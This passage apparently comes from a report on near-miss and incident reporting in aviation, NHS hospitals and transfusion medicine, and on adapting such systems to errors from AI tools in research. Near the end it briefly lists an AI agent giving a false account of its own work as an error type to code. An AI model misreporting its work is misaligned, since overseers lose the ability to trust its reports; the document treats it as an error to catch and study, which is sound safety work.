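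Still, the FAA had more evidence than the ASRS reports. The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the agency had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. Some of the hazards remained almost two years later, according to a National Academies study covered by Daleo (2026) in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*. NASA had done its part by publishing the warnings, but it had no power to move a helicopter route.

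NASA's anniversary newsletter credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions during critical phases of flight, and with contributing to the origins of collision-avoidance systems. It also says the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is unknowable. The case for the system rests on examples like the corrected chart, which are individually convincing but don't measure its overall effect.

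### A pilot's licence and a researcher's reputation

The comparison with AI also works best in the chart case. Many crews use the same chart, so one report can lead to a correction for all of them. Many scientists likewise use the same model, and its developer could respond to reports as the chart's publisher does, although a wrong answer from a model is harder to correct than a printed altitude.

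The incentive carries over much less well. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has reason to think the FAA will hear about it anyway, so a receipt from NASA is worth having. But once the student who copied the tenfold dilution error into her protocol has corrected it with her colleague, nobody outside the laboratory is likely to find out. Filing a report would create a lasting record of a mistake that otherwise leaves none, and a waiver would give her nothing in return.

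Her reputation also depends on many people. Her supervisor might trust her less, a co-author might recheck her earlier work, and a hiring committee might hear about it. A university could promise not to discipline her, but no institution can promise that her colleagues will think as well of her as before. Legal privilege, which protects some medical reports, wouldn't help with that either. Aviation has not fully solved this problem. Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that investigators found a fear of retaliation for raising safety issues in the FAA's own air traffic organisation.

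NASA also runs a railway version of ASRS, which it expects to receive about 4,000 reports a year. This version may be a closer model for the part that institutions do control. It protects reporters from discipline by their employer as well as from government penalties, and this protection depends on agreements between the railway regulator and individual carriers. Universities could sign similar agreements.

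Researchers who fear for their reputations would have to rely mainly on confidentiality for the kind of reassurance that the waiver gives pilots, and confidentiality is harder to provide in research. Thousands of crews fly the same approach, but perhaps only one laboratory treats a particular cell line with a particular drug. The chat log, often the most useful evidence of what an AI system did, may contain an unpublished idea that identifies the researcher. If analysts removed every identifying detail, they might also remove the evidence of what caused the error.

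The exclusion for accidents would also cause problems in research. A pilot normally knows on landing whether there has been an accident, but a researcher who reports a caught error may learn years later that a copy of it survived in another protocol and ended up in a published result. If protection excluded errors that caused harm, she couldn't know when she filed whether she was protected.

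## Hospital reporting in England and trials of feedback and rewards

Between January and March 2026, a national database in England received 804,069 reports of patient safety incidents, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). That is more than six times as many as NASA expects to receive from American aviation in a year. England has collected these reports since 2003, long enough for researchers to test whether hospitals that report more are also safer. Hospitals in several countries have tried to increase reporting through training, shorter forms, feedback and money, which provides some evidence of what persuades busy professionals to report an error they have already dealt with.

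### From the first English system to the second

The National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) opened in 2003 and collected reports from across the National Health Service (NHS) of events that harmed a patient or could have. Staff usually filled in a form in their hospital's software. They picked the type of incident, the place and the degree of harm from menus, then described in their own words what had happened and what they had done about it. The hospital later uploaded the reports to the national database.

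Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed the 5.9 million reports that general hospitals filed up to May 2013. The people reporting graded 70.3% of the incidents as causing no harm and 0.9% as causing severe harm or death. The "no harm" grade covers both near misses and incidents that were not caught but by luck caused no harm, so 70.3% is not the share of near misses.

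The NHS closed the old system in June 2024 because its infrastructure was ageing, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026). The replacement, Learn From Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), had started three years earlier. Reports now reach it as staff record them, without a separate upload. The median delay between an incident and its arrival in the national data was between 18 and 32 days for most of the old system's final years and is now zero. Anyone can file a report, including patients and members of the public, and providers without their own reporting software can use an online form. LFPSE also accepts reports of risks, worrying outcomes and good care, but 97% of reports still concern incidents.

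Of the 739,846 incidents from early 2026 that had a harm grade, 64% caused no physical harm and another 30% caused low harm. The total had hardly changed from the 743,413 graded incidents a year earlier in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January, February, March 2025)*. Nearly all of the reports come from the large organisations that run hospitals, mental health services and ambulances. Family doctors' practices can use the same service, and their contracts oblige them to connect to it, but only 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded any incidents that quarter, for a total of 1,554. A research group is closer in size to a family practice than to a hospital and, like a practice, is unlikely to have a safety office reminding people to file. Giving research groups access to a national form may therefore produce very few reports by itself.

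The change of system also altered the apparent severity of incidents. NHS England compared monthly averages from the periods when each system was dominant:

| Degree of physical harm | NRLS, January 2021–September 2023 | LFPSE, July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
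| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Reported deaths more than doubled, but NHS England thinks it unlikely that patients came to more harm. Under the old system, hospitals could check the harm grade before uploading a report. Staff may also have misunderstood the new form, or given harmless incidents lower priority. Records in the two data sets are not directly linked, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributed. Anyone who revises a taxonomy could avoid some of this trouble by coding the same sample of reports under both versions before switching.

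The transition report compares what the two systems collected but does not test whether the new one has led to safer care or more useful reports. Some hospital staff have found changes of reporting software disruptive. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinicians at an English maternity unit, who described losing the history of earlier incidents and not knowing how the new platform tracked them. Their complaints concerned the hospital's own software, not the national database.

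### Why report counts cannot rank hospitals

Regulators have used reporting rates to help judge hospitals. Howell and colleagues tested this practice with 2011 data from hospital trusts, which are NHS organisations that run one or more hospitals. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. Trusts' reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with their death rates, adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, and no significant link with patients' ratings of their care.

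They did find some weak links with a national survey of NHS staff:

| What staff said | Correlation with the trust's reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff get feedback about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 |
| The trust treats reports confidentially | 0.17 |
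| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

All of these except the 0.09 were statistically significant. But even with a correlation of 0.26, encouragement accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts rank on reporting, and feedback accounts for 4%. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a trust that receives many reports has more to give feedback about. If reporting rates measured danger, we would expect them to be higher where more staff had seen an incident, but that correlation was the weakest in the table.

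Howell and colleagues found no link between hospitals' reporting rates and mortality. This is a good reason not to judge a hospital by its reporting rate, but it leaves open whether reporting makes hospitals safer. Most reports concern events that do little or no harm, and preventing more of them might not change the number of deaths. The mortality measure is also crude, and they cite a study in which it was only weakly associated with deaths that better care could have avoided. They also write that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their own regression shows no significant association (p = 0.49).

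The counts also depend on how willing staff are to report, as the reporting formula implies. Most errors never reach the system. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison with patients' case notes, which found that the national system had recorded only 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

In early 2026, acute hospital trusts using the present system recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. Care in one trust is unlikely to be fourteen times as dangerous as in another, and NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

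Differences within and between hospitals are equally ambiguous. Howell and colleagues found that reports from pharmacies had about three times the odds of describing harmless incidents. Pharmacists may catch more errors because they scrutinise prescriptions, or more errors may begin in pharmacies. In Japan, *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (Fujita, Seto and colleagues, 2021) found fewer reports per bed in hospitals that had standardised their equipment. The lower count would be good news if standard equipment prevents mistakes, as it may, but the data can't confirm that.

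### Why clinicians leave caught errors unreported

Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, surveyed 116 surgeons and urologists at the University of Kentucky, 39 of whom replied. Two thirds of respondents felt that when an incident is reported, the person is written up rather than the problem. Twelve of 15 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 13 of 23 senior doctors said that staff never, rarely or only sometimes report a mistake caught before it reaches the patient.

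Two thirds of the senior surgeons thought that people in authority were open to safety concerns from staff, but only three of the 15 residents did. There were too few respondents for the exact shares to mean much. Still, a principal investigator who feels sure that students would report problems may be as badly informed as the senior surgeons were.

Nurses give similar reasons for not reporting in many countries. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies, most of them questionnaires, and found that nurses feared discipline, legal action and the loss of their colleagues' respect. Many were also unsure what they should report. Some saw near misses as a routine part of the job, or did not count them as errors. Nurses commonly intended to report but often did not. In one study, about half of the nurses had experienced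 an adverse event, and 71% of those had not reported it.

The largest recent survey is specifically about near misses. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed questionnaires from 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital with two campuses. In the previous twelve months, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, most often a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of these nurses, 1,073 (69.2%) had filed no report. The survey counted lucky escapes as well as intercepted errors as near misses. The other 30.8% is the share of nurses who reported at least one near miss, not the share of near misses that were reported.

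Li and colleagues then compared nurses who had filed a report with those who had not. The strongest predictor was a nurse's opinion of the reporting system. Nurses who rated it one standard deviation higher had about 2.2 times the odds of having reported, after adjustment for their other answers and circumstances. Those who felt more deterred, for instance by fear of blame or lack of time, had lower odds. Willingness to speak up to surgeons and senior staff made no significant difference after accounting for the other factors.

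This fits the habit of fixing and forgetting that Hewitt and Chreim described. In the dilution example, the colleague readily questioned the volume, but her willingness to speak up would not have led her to open a reporting form.

The result does not prove that a simpler form would bring in more reports. The nurses answered all the questions at one time, and those who had filed a report had already learned how, so reporting may have made the system seem easier. The rating also combined ease of use with knowing how to report, getting feedback and believing that reports prevent harm. The association persisted when Li and colleagues removed the question about feedback, whose answer was most likely to depend on having reported before. To find out whether a better system causes more reporting, researchers have to change the system and observe what people do.

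### Trials of training, easier forms and feedback

Researchers in South Australia did this in 2003. Evans (2006) had surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six hospitals about what kept them from reporting, and the researchers used the answers to shape a package of changes. Evans and colleagues published the resulting study in 2007. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, lists it as a controlled trial with ten hospital units in each group.

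For 40 weeks, staff in the ten intervention units could report on a one-page form, which replaced a three-page one, or by telephone to a nurse at any hour. Reports went first to a patient safety manager, because some nurses feared that their own managers would use the reports against staff. The researchers also held training sessions, put up posters explaining what to report, and sent newsletters about what investigations had found.

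Allowing for different starting points, the package added 60 reports per 10,000 occupied bed days on inpatient wards compared with the control units (95% confidence interval 24 to 97), and 40 per 10,000 attendances in emergency departments (17 to 62). Reporting did not improve in intensive care units. Doctors' reporting increased in emergency departments but not on the wards, and they still made only 5% of all reports.

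This is reasonable evidence that hospitals can raise reporting, though the researchers could not assign most of the city units at random. Reports also doubled in the medical and surgical control units, perhaps because some staff worked in both groups. Every intervention unit received the whole package, so nobody can tell which part worked. The three units that held at least three feedback sessions for doctors produced more doctors' reports than the other seven combined, which suggests that feedback helped. But doctors who attend such sessions may be more willing to report anyway, and the total was only 57 reports.

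Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* summarises a review by Parmelli and colleagues, who found four studies that met their criteria. Two showed a significant rise in reporting and two did not. In one of the studies that showed a rise, it appeared only from the ninth month. The reviewers judged the evidence too weak to guide practice.

Studies of residents have found large relative gains from low starting points. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, residents at one hospital took a safety course, and reports from the hospital's residents rose from 19 in the eight months before the course to 44 in the eight months after it began. In a control group, the self-reported frequency of reporting did not change. Most residents already intended to report before the course, and their intentions stayed the same. The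 number who said they had filed a report did not rise significantly, so some of the increase may have come from existing reporters filing more often.

That increase held for another eight months. In *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, a before-and-after study, residents' reports rose from 15 to 29 a month and stayed up for nine months after the last intervention. These results are encouraging, but the follow-up was too short to show whether the increases last several years, after the trained residents have moved on. Research groups have a similar turnover of students and postdocs.

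Training does not work everywhere. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes a game meant to teach junior doctors why reporting matters. Reporting changed after the game in one hospital but not in a second, where about three quarters of the participants said they discussed their concerns informally. Those doctors were already sharing what they noticed, but not in a form that anyone could search or count.

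Quick personal replies look more promising. Anderson and colleagues describe a controlled before-and-after study by Ngo and colleagues (2022), in which a physician replied within a week to each physician's report and explained what the hospital had done about it. The share of reports that came from physicians doubled. The evidence that general feedback on a doctor's work increases reporting is much weaker. In *The association between attendings’ feedback and residents’ reporting of near-misses*, Sudan, Lewalski and colleagues (2019) linked such feedback to more reporting among 28 emergency residents. However, the residents had reported only eight near misses in total, and the link appeared only after statistical adjustment.

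Fujita and colleagues' survey of 603 Japanese hospitals suggests that the kind of response matters. Hospitals that used root cause analysis, a structured search for the underlying reasons for an event, received 1.33 more reports per bed each year than hospitals with no specific method. The average was about four reports per bed. Hospitals that turned incidents into manuals or case studies also received more, but regularly tallying incidents was not associated with more reports. Staff may report more when they can see that somebody has looked into the cause, or hospitals with many reports may be more likely to invest in analysing them. Fewer than one in five of the hospitals approached took part, and those that did may care more about safety than the rest.

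Replying as quickly as in Ngo and colleagues' study would be harder in AI-assisted research. A laboratory safety officer could tell a student within a week that a faulty protocol had been corrected, but would have to wait for the model's developer before giving any news about the model itself.

### Payments and awards

A children's residency programme tried money after it had tried several other things. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* describes how the programme added one measure after another over 30 months:

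| Stage | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before the programme | 0.6 |
| Better education | 5.8 |
| Involvement of the hospital's leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback to residents | 12.3 |
| Financial incentive | 16.6 |

The programme aimed for more than 13 reports a month, and residents reached that consistently only after payment began. Yet the differences between successive stages were not statistically significant, and reports had been rising throughout. Nobody knows how many residents would have filed reports by then without payment, or whether payment would have worked without the earlier steps. The article credits feedback with the biggest increase, but by its averages education added the most (5.2 reports a month), followed by payment (4.3) and feedback (3.5).

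Reporting remained higher for six months after the programme ended. However, *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, an interview study of Indonesian nurses, cites a randomised experiment in which incentives increased people's motivation to report safety problems, but only for a short time.

Paying for each report is especially risky for AI errors because a researcher can produce wrong answers at will by asking a chatbot hard questions, whereas a medical resident has to wait for something to go wrong on the ward. Many of those wrong answers would be rejected outputs rather than near misses. If a university wanted to pay people, it would do better to pay for the time spent writing a detailed account of a confirmed near miss.

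Some organisations instead give reporters "good catch" awards, which publicly thank them for stopping an error. The residents' payments are poor evidence of whether these awards work, because a public thank-you costs little and may mean more to a professional than a small sum. Calling the event a good catch also presents it as a success, which might ease the fear of being written up. But the awards usually name the winner, and a student who let an AI error into a protocol and then caught it might not want the publicity. If a colleague caught the error instead, the colleague would be easier to praise, provided that the praise did not identify the student.

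### More reports, or more useful ones

Nearly all of these studies measured success by the number of reports. The content of the reports also matters, because a programme can double the number by collecting more accounts of problems everyone already knows about.

In the South Australian trial, falls made up 36% of the reports from the intervention units at the start and 24% during the trial. The number of reported falls doubled, but staff also began to report more problems with documentation, treatment decisions and aggression. Problems with human performance made up 7.2% of the reports that staff phoned in but only 2.3% of those on the one-page form. Staff may have chosen the telephone for those events, or the nurse taking the call may have drawn out details that the form did not. Calls took a little over nine minutes on average, not much longer than a careful written report would take.

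A greater variety of reports does not show that harm fell. To show that the extra reports were useful, a study would have to follow them through to a change in practice and then measure whether the error became rarer, and these trials stopped well short of that.

### When reports outnumber the people who can act on them

Critics of incident reporting object that hospitals already collect far more reports than they can analyse, so getting staff to file more only adds to the backlog. Anderson and colleagues cite interviews in which eleven international experts on patient safety listed poor processing of reports among the main obstacles, because high volumes make the events most worth studying hard to find. The English figures support this objection, since reading a single quarter's reports at five minutes each would keep about 140 full-time analysts busy for the whole quarter.

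National totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because much of the work is local. In the Canadian hospital that Hewitt and Chreim studied, clinical managers investigated reports from their own areas, physicians assessed the harm, and another group looked for problems that affected the whole hospital. A manager who knows the ward can often deal with a report in minutes, but the reporter may be afraid of that manager.

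NHS England suggests using harm grades to decide which reports to read first. This makes sense for serious injuries, but it leaves near misses until last. A mislaid form and a tenfold overdose that a pharmacist stops would both get the grade "no harm". Triage would work better for near misses if it used potential severity, although somebody would first have to rate it.

Howell and colleagues propose that staff report only a few tightly defined kinds of incident nationally, and that local systems capture why incidents happen instead of how often. They expect the free-text descriptions to be more valuable than the counts. However, a narrow list will miss problems that nobody foresaw, which is a serious drawback for AI tools that change every few months. A research system could instead limit the volume by asking only for errors that had already slipped past at least one check. That would exclude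 most trivial cases without requiring anyone to predict what the next model will get wrong.

Software can also do much of the reading. Beecham and colleagues used two AI tools to sort 400 reports from the maternity unit, with researchers reviewing and correcting the categories. They found discrepancies in documentation in 29% of the reports, and problems with communication and with transfers between wards in 26% each. But the clinicians they interviewed said that colleagues often left out near misses, bullying and difficulties with patients who spoke little English, and software cannot find patterns in events that nobody recorded. The form's compulsory fields and menus also encouraged people to write short descriptions of tasks.

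Automated reading therefore answers only half of the objection, because someone still has to investigate the cause, make a change and tell the person who reported it. Hospitals often fall short on these steps. One midwife told Beecham and colleagues that she had often added recommendations to her reports, but "I don't ever recall getting any response back from that". Others had received stock replies such as "we are recruiting". In Kentucky, most of the surgeons believed that their supervisors acted on safety concerns, yet about two thirds said they did not hear what had changed. A reporting system for research should accept only as many reports as its staff can investigate and answer, even if its software could read many more.

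## Transfusion medicine and the classification of caught errors

A report of a caught error helps others only if somebody can later find it and compare it with similar reports, which depends on the codes attached to it. Transfusion staff have been coding near misses since the 1990s. They have good reason to, because a patient who receives red cells of an incompatible ABO blood group may die.

Transfusion technologists are no keener than nurses or surgeons to report mistakes they have already fixed. In *Organization of event reporting data for sense making and system improvement*, Kaplan and Rabin Fastman cite a survey of hospital transfusion services in which 91% of technologists said they would report a mistake that harmed a patient, but only 27% would report one they had caught and corrected themselves. Kaplan and Rabin Fastman argue that organisations tend to disregard events that don't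 fit their classification, so a classification with no category for caught errors will discourage people from reporting them.

### What MERS-TM records

In the 1990s, reports of transfusion errors to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contained little about causes. Kaplan, Battles and colleagues developed the Medical Event Reporting System for Transfusion Medicine (MERS-TM) to fill this gap and tested it on 503 reports from two blood centres and two hospital transfusion services (*Identification and classification of the causes of events in transfusion medicine*, 1998).

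Jeannie Callum, who ran transfusion medicine at a three-site hospital in Toronto, explained the main codes at the FDA's *Workshop on Best Practices for Reducing Transfusion Errors* (2002):

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Step that went wrong, on the ward | Sample collection, sample handling, product request, transfusion |
| Step that went wrong, in the blood bank | Product checking, sample testing, unit selection, unit manipulation, unit storage, unit issue |
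| Potential severity | 1: death or serious injury; 2: minor or passing injury; 3: no realistic potential for harm |
| Recovery | 1: none, patient harmed; 2: none, patient unharmed; 3: near miss, unplanned recovery; 4: near miss, planned recovery |

Staff also record the step at which someone caught the error. This step and the step that failed have separate codes, so an analyst can compare them across hundreds of reports.

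A planned recovery comes from a check designed to catch errors, such as a computer alarm when a technologist tries to issue blood without irradiating it first. An unplanned recovery depends on someone happening to notice. Coders might disagree about whether a person or chance caught the dilution error, but under MERS-TM the colleague's question would clearly count as an unplanned recovery. A laboratory with many unplanned recoveries is relying on luck, even if its catch rate is high.

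Causes are classified separately, using the Eindhoven Classification Model, which safety researchers also use in industry. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) lists all 20 of its codes. Four are technical, such as poor design of equipment, software or forms. Five are organisational, such as unrealistic protocols or a habit of tolerating risk. Nine are human, from a slip of the hand to a failure to check a patient's wristband. The last two cover patient-related factors and causes that fit no other code.

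To find the causes, an analyst draws a tree with the event at the top and keeps asking why it happened. The analyst stops when an answer lies outside the investigators' control or would add nothing, then codes the causes at the bottom of the tree. One event can have several causes. Kaplan and Rabin Fastman also give the tree a recovery side, which separates noticing that something is wrong from working out what it is and correcting it.

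### One tube, three members of staff

*Error Reports with No Harm* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) describes a case that shows how the codes work, taken from the latest annual report of Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), the UK's national scheme for reporting transfusion errors and reactions.

A resident doctor took a blood sample and gave it to a locum, a temporary doctor, to label. The locum could not use the label printer and passed the tube to a nurse. The nurse was reluctant to label a sample that someone else had taken, but did not feel confident enough to object and knew that a delay might get the surgery cancelled. The tube was labelled with another patient's name. The laboratory caught the error because the blood group did not match the named patient's earlier record.

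An analyst could code the case like this:

| Question | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which step went wrong? | Sample collection | The blood and the label belonged to different patients |
| Why? | Organisational: culture | The nurse did not feel able to refuse |
| Why? | Organisational: management priorities | Avoiding a delay took precedence over safe labelling |
| Why? | Human: verification | Nobody confirmed whose blood was in the tube |
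| Which step caught it? | Sample testing | The laboratory compared the result with an earlier one |
| What kind of recovery? | 4: planned | The comparison is a routine check |
| How bad could it have been? | 1: death or serious injury | The patient could have received incompatible blood |

Kaplan and Rabin Fastman advise looking for technical and organisational causes before human ones, because analysts who start with the person often overlook the other causes. In this case, an analyst who started with the nurse might have stopped at "verification" and recommended more training. SHOT advises that whoever takes a sample should label it immediately at the patient's side, which would have removed both handovers.

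Some of the codes are debatable. The locum's lack of printer access could be a technical cause, if the problem was where the printer stood, or an organisational one, if nobody had given temporary staff a login.

### Three years of reports in Toronto

Callum's hospital introduced MERS-TM in February 1999 and recorded about 2,300 events in the next three years, 90 per cent of them near misses. The hospital transfused nearly 35,000 units of red cells in that time, and none of the recorded events harmed a patient. *Experience with the medical event reporting system for transfusion medicine*, by Callum, Merkley and colleagues, reports that the total number of recorded events had reached 4,670 by the end of 2002.

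The blood bank detected 98% of the first 2,300 events, and Callum said that the hospital had not managed to get more reports from the wards. In June 2001 her team looked for unreported errors by watching 98 transfusions from the moment the blood left the blood bank. Only about one in five included all ten required steps. Four of the errors the team saw could have killed or seriously injured someone. In three cases, staff had skipped the bedside identity check or done it incorrectly.

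SHOT had the same problem, and warned in its report for 2001–02 that errors caught in the laboratory were well reported, while ward staff corrected their errors on the spot and might tell nobody. A research group that introduced automatic checks of references and code would probably see the same imbalance, because the software would log every error it caught and people at the bench would not log all of theirs.

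Reporting also depended heavily on two people. When Callum and the hospital's quality assurance officer both took six months of parental leave at about the same time, the number of reported events halved.

The severity codes were easy to misread as a sign of improvement. At the largest site, the share of events with the potential for death or serious injury fell from 9% in 1999 to 4% in 2001, but much of this fall came from staff reporting more minor errors. Callum also showed the number of potentially serious events, which went up and down with no clear decline.

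The codes were more useful for testing remedies. Neither education nor a redesigned form with a more prominent instruction to sign it had a visible effect on errors in collecting samples or ordering blood. Callum's team then concentrated on product requests in the cardiovascular intensive care unit, where staff often ordered blood for the wrong patient or ordered the wrong product. Patients were coming out of heart surgery without wristbands, because their arms had lines in them and surgeons had prepared their legs for vein grafts. Staff began taping the bands to patients' foreheads and stamping the blood request forms before the operation, when there was no rush. This type of error almost disappeared in that unit but continued in the critical care unit next door, which had similar nurses and patients. The comparison was small and not randomised, but few hospital reporting studies showed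 that a particular error became rarer.

### What SHOT's near misses show

SHOT analysed 4,046 reports for 2025, and 1,370 of them (33.9%) were near misses. In an overview chapter of the same annual report, Hughes and Poles give the commonest kinds:

| Kind of near miss | Reports |
|---|---|
| Wrong blood in tube | 992 |
| Handling and storage errors | 129 |
| Wrong component selected, issued or collected | 105 |
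| Right blood for the right patient, but with labelling or identification errors | 65 |
| Special requirements not met, such as irradiation | 52 |
| Other | 27 |

"Wrong blood in tube" covers cases like the nurse's, where the blood and the label belong to different people. The 992 reports were the most SHOT had ever received in a year. Laboratories caught 81% of these errors, 329 during testing and 475 when authorising the results. For most other errors, the laboratory is not the last check. In one case, a porter fetched blood meant for another patient with the same first name and surname, and nurses at the bedside noticed that the date of birth and identification number were wrong.

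Knowing which check caught an error also helps to estimate what it misses. Comparing a new blood group with an earlier one can expose a mix-up only if the two patients have different groups. Hospitals supplied both groups for 719 of the mix-ups, and the two patients had the same ABO group in 140 of them (19%). Pairing patients at random would produce a match about a third of the time, given how common each group was in these reports. Many same-group mix-ups therefore probably went undetected. They are less dangerous for that transfusion, but they come from the same bedside lapses.

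The comparison is also useless for a patient with no earlier record. At the 2002 workshop, Harold Kaplan used SHOT's near-miss data to argue that the most dangerous sample errors were correctly labelled tubes containing another patient's blood. He suggested taking two samples before treating anyone as having a blood group other than O, since laboratories can give group O red cells to patients of any ABO group. UK hospitals now have such a policy. WCBS, a South African blood service, has a similar one: if the blood bank has no record of an earlier transfusion, it asks the ward for a second sample. In 58 of SHOT's cases from 2025, the older sample was the wrong one, and the second sample often revealed this. One such error dated from 2009.

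This change did more to catch errors than to prevent them. Mistakes in taking blood already made up 50% to 60% of the near-miss reports that SHOT received between 2000 and 2003, and they still dominate. Some of the recent rise may come from better detection. Electronic labelling at the bedside might prevent more of these mistakes. Sites that had it reported 50% fewer mislabelled samples in NHSBT's *2022 audit of blood sample collection report*, although those sites may differ in other ways.

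The same audit found 92 cases of wrong blood in tube in one month at 179 sites. At that rate there would be about 1,100 a year, but SHOT received only 890 reports for 2022. The laboratories also rejected 23,584 samples that month. These are the transfusion equivalent of rejected outputs, and asking for a report on each would be impractical. But rejected samples can still point to more serious errors. Kaplan described a Johns Hopkins study in which samples rejected for incomplete or faulty labels were 40 times as likely as others to have a blood group discrepancy. A research group could likewise use software to count rejected outputs, and then look more closely at tasks where the count was high.

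The most common near misses are not necessarily the errors most likely to escape detection. In Canada's national system, described in the Government of Canada's *Transfusion Error Surveillance System (TESS)*, most of the errors that escaped detection between 2012 and 2016 arose when staff requested blood products or gave the transfusion. Sample errors are numerous in SHOT's near-miss figures partly because laboratories are good at catching them. A university that spent its whole safety budget on the most frequently reported AI error could be strengthening a check that already works.

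### How often two people choose the same code

These comparisons mean little if the codes depend on who assigns them. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If coders would match on 40% of reports by chance and they match on 82%, they have gained 42 of the 60 percentage points available above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.70.

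Agreement on the broad Eindhoven categories is fairly good. Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, had analysts recode causes from 150 reports and found a kappa of 0.71 for the main categories and 0.63 for the finest ones. Those analysts were experienced. Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis*, tested trained committees of staff from intensive care units for newborns and children:

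| Distinction | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Technical, organisational or human | 0.70–0.81 |
| Type of human error (a slip, a misapplied rule or a lack of knowledge) | 0.53–0.59 |
| Type of rule-based error, such as verification or monitoring | 0.40–0.47 |

The "verification" code in the mislabelling case belongs to the last row, so a second committee might well have chosen another.

Analysts disagree even more about what the causes are. Smits, Janssen and colleagues had a separate set of 150 reports analysed twice from the beginning. The two descriptions of the causes matched in 54% of comparisons, matched partly in 17% and did not match in 29%. Kappa for the number of causes was only 0.46. Analysts who agree closely on how to code causes may therefore still identify different causes in the same report.

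Coding can also affect which cause ranks first. In SHOT's chart of primary causes, failure to identify the patient accounts for 40% of wrong-blood-in-tube cases and labelling away from the patient for 34%. But both errors occurred in 219 of those 729 cases, so the order depends partly on which one somebody chose to call primary. The Eindhoven model avoids this choice by allowing several causes.

### Few categories or many

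Kaplan and Rabin Fastman defend the small number of codes in MERS-TM. A very detailed scheme may describe each event more accurately, but if every event gets its own description, nobody can see a trend. The agreement figures also support using fewer codes, because people apply broad categories more consistently.

The number of reports matters too. The 54 reports from Laboratory B in the earlier example would average 18 per category with three categories, but fewer than three per category with 20. Van der Schaaf, who developed the Eindhoven scheme, recommends at least 50 reports to profile the causes of errors in one department. Few research groups would collect that many before their staff and AI tools had changed.

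Broad categories rarely suggest what to do. "Human error in sample collection" would not have led anyone in Toronto to tape a wristband to a forehead. That idea came from knowing the step and the circumstances, and a written account can supply the circumstances without extra codes. The best compromise is to nest the codes, so that analysts count trends at the level where people agree and use the finer codes and the narratives to investigate. Software that searches for similar reports also reduces the need to create a category for every question in advance. Kaplan and Rabin Fastman recommended such software long before language models could do the searching.

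### Who should assign the codes

Reporters know things that nobody else can recover, such as what made them suspicious, but they are often poor judges of severity and cause. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined 81 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had put in the most serious category. It found that 19 did not meet the hospital's own criteria for that category, and that 31 of the reports lacked vital information.

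Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues sensibly separated reporting from analysis. Staff in ten Dutch emergency departments described events on a pocket-sized card or a longer form. A researcher visited once or twice a week to interview the reporters and code the causes, leaving out the reporters' guesses about what might have gone wrong. The study collected 522 reports and identified 845 causes, but it needed a trained analyst with time for an interview about every event. The committees that Snijders and colleagues studied analysed only 55% of the eligible reports in their first year.

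For AI-assisted research, the reporter should state what the AI system produced, where the error went and which check caught it. An analyst who understands the method should assign the causes, and a second analyst should recode a sample to show how reliable the reporting system's statistics are. Ratings of potential severity need similar care.

### What research can borrow

The separate code for the successful check would work in almost any laboratory. It takes seconds to record, and the reporter usually knows which check caught the error. If the dilution report listed the colleague's memory as an unplanned recovery, the laboratory could replace it with a planned one, such as a second calculation before anyone prepares a plate.

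The Eindhoven causes would need more adaptation. The assistant's wrong volume, an invented reference and an agent's false account of its own work would all get the code "technical, external", which covers any technical failure outside the organisation's control. A laboratory might not mind, but the developer would learn almost nothing from the code. Smits, Janssen and colleagues found that external causes also produced most of the disagreements, and they proposed merging all external causes into one category. That makes sense for a hospital ward, which can't fix another department's problems, but a system meant to inform developers needs more detail about external causes, perhaps from a taxonomy of AI incidents.

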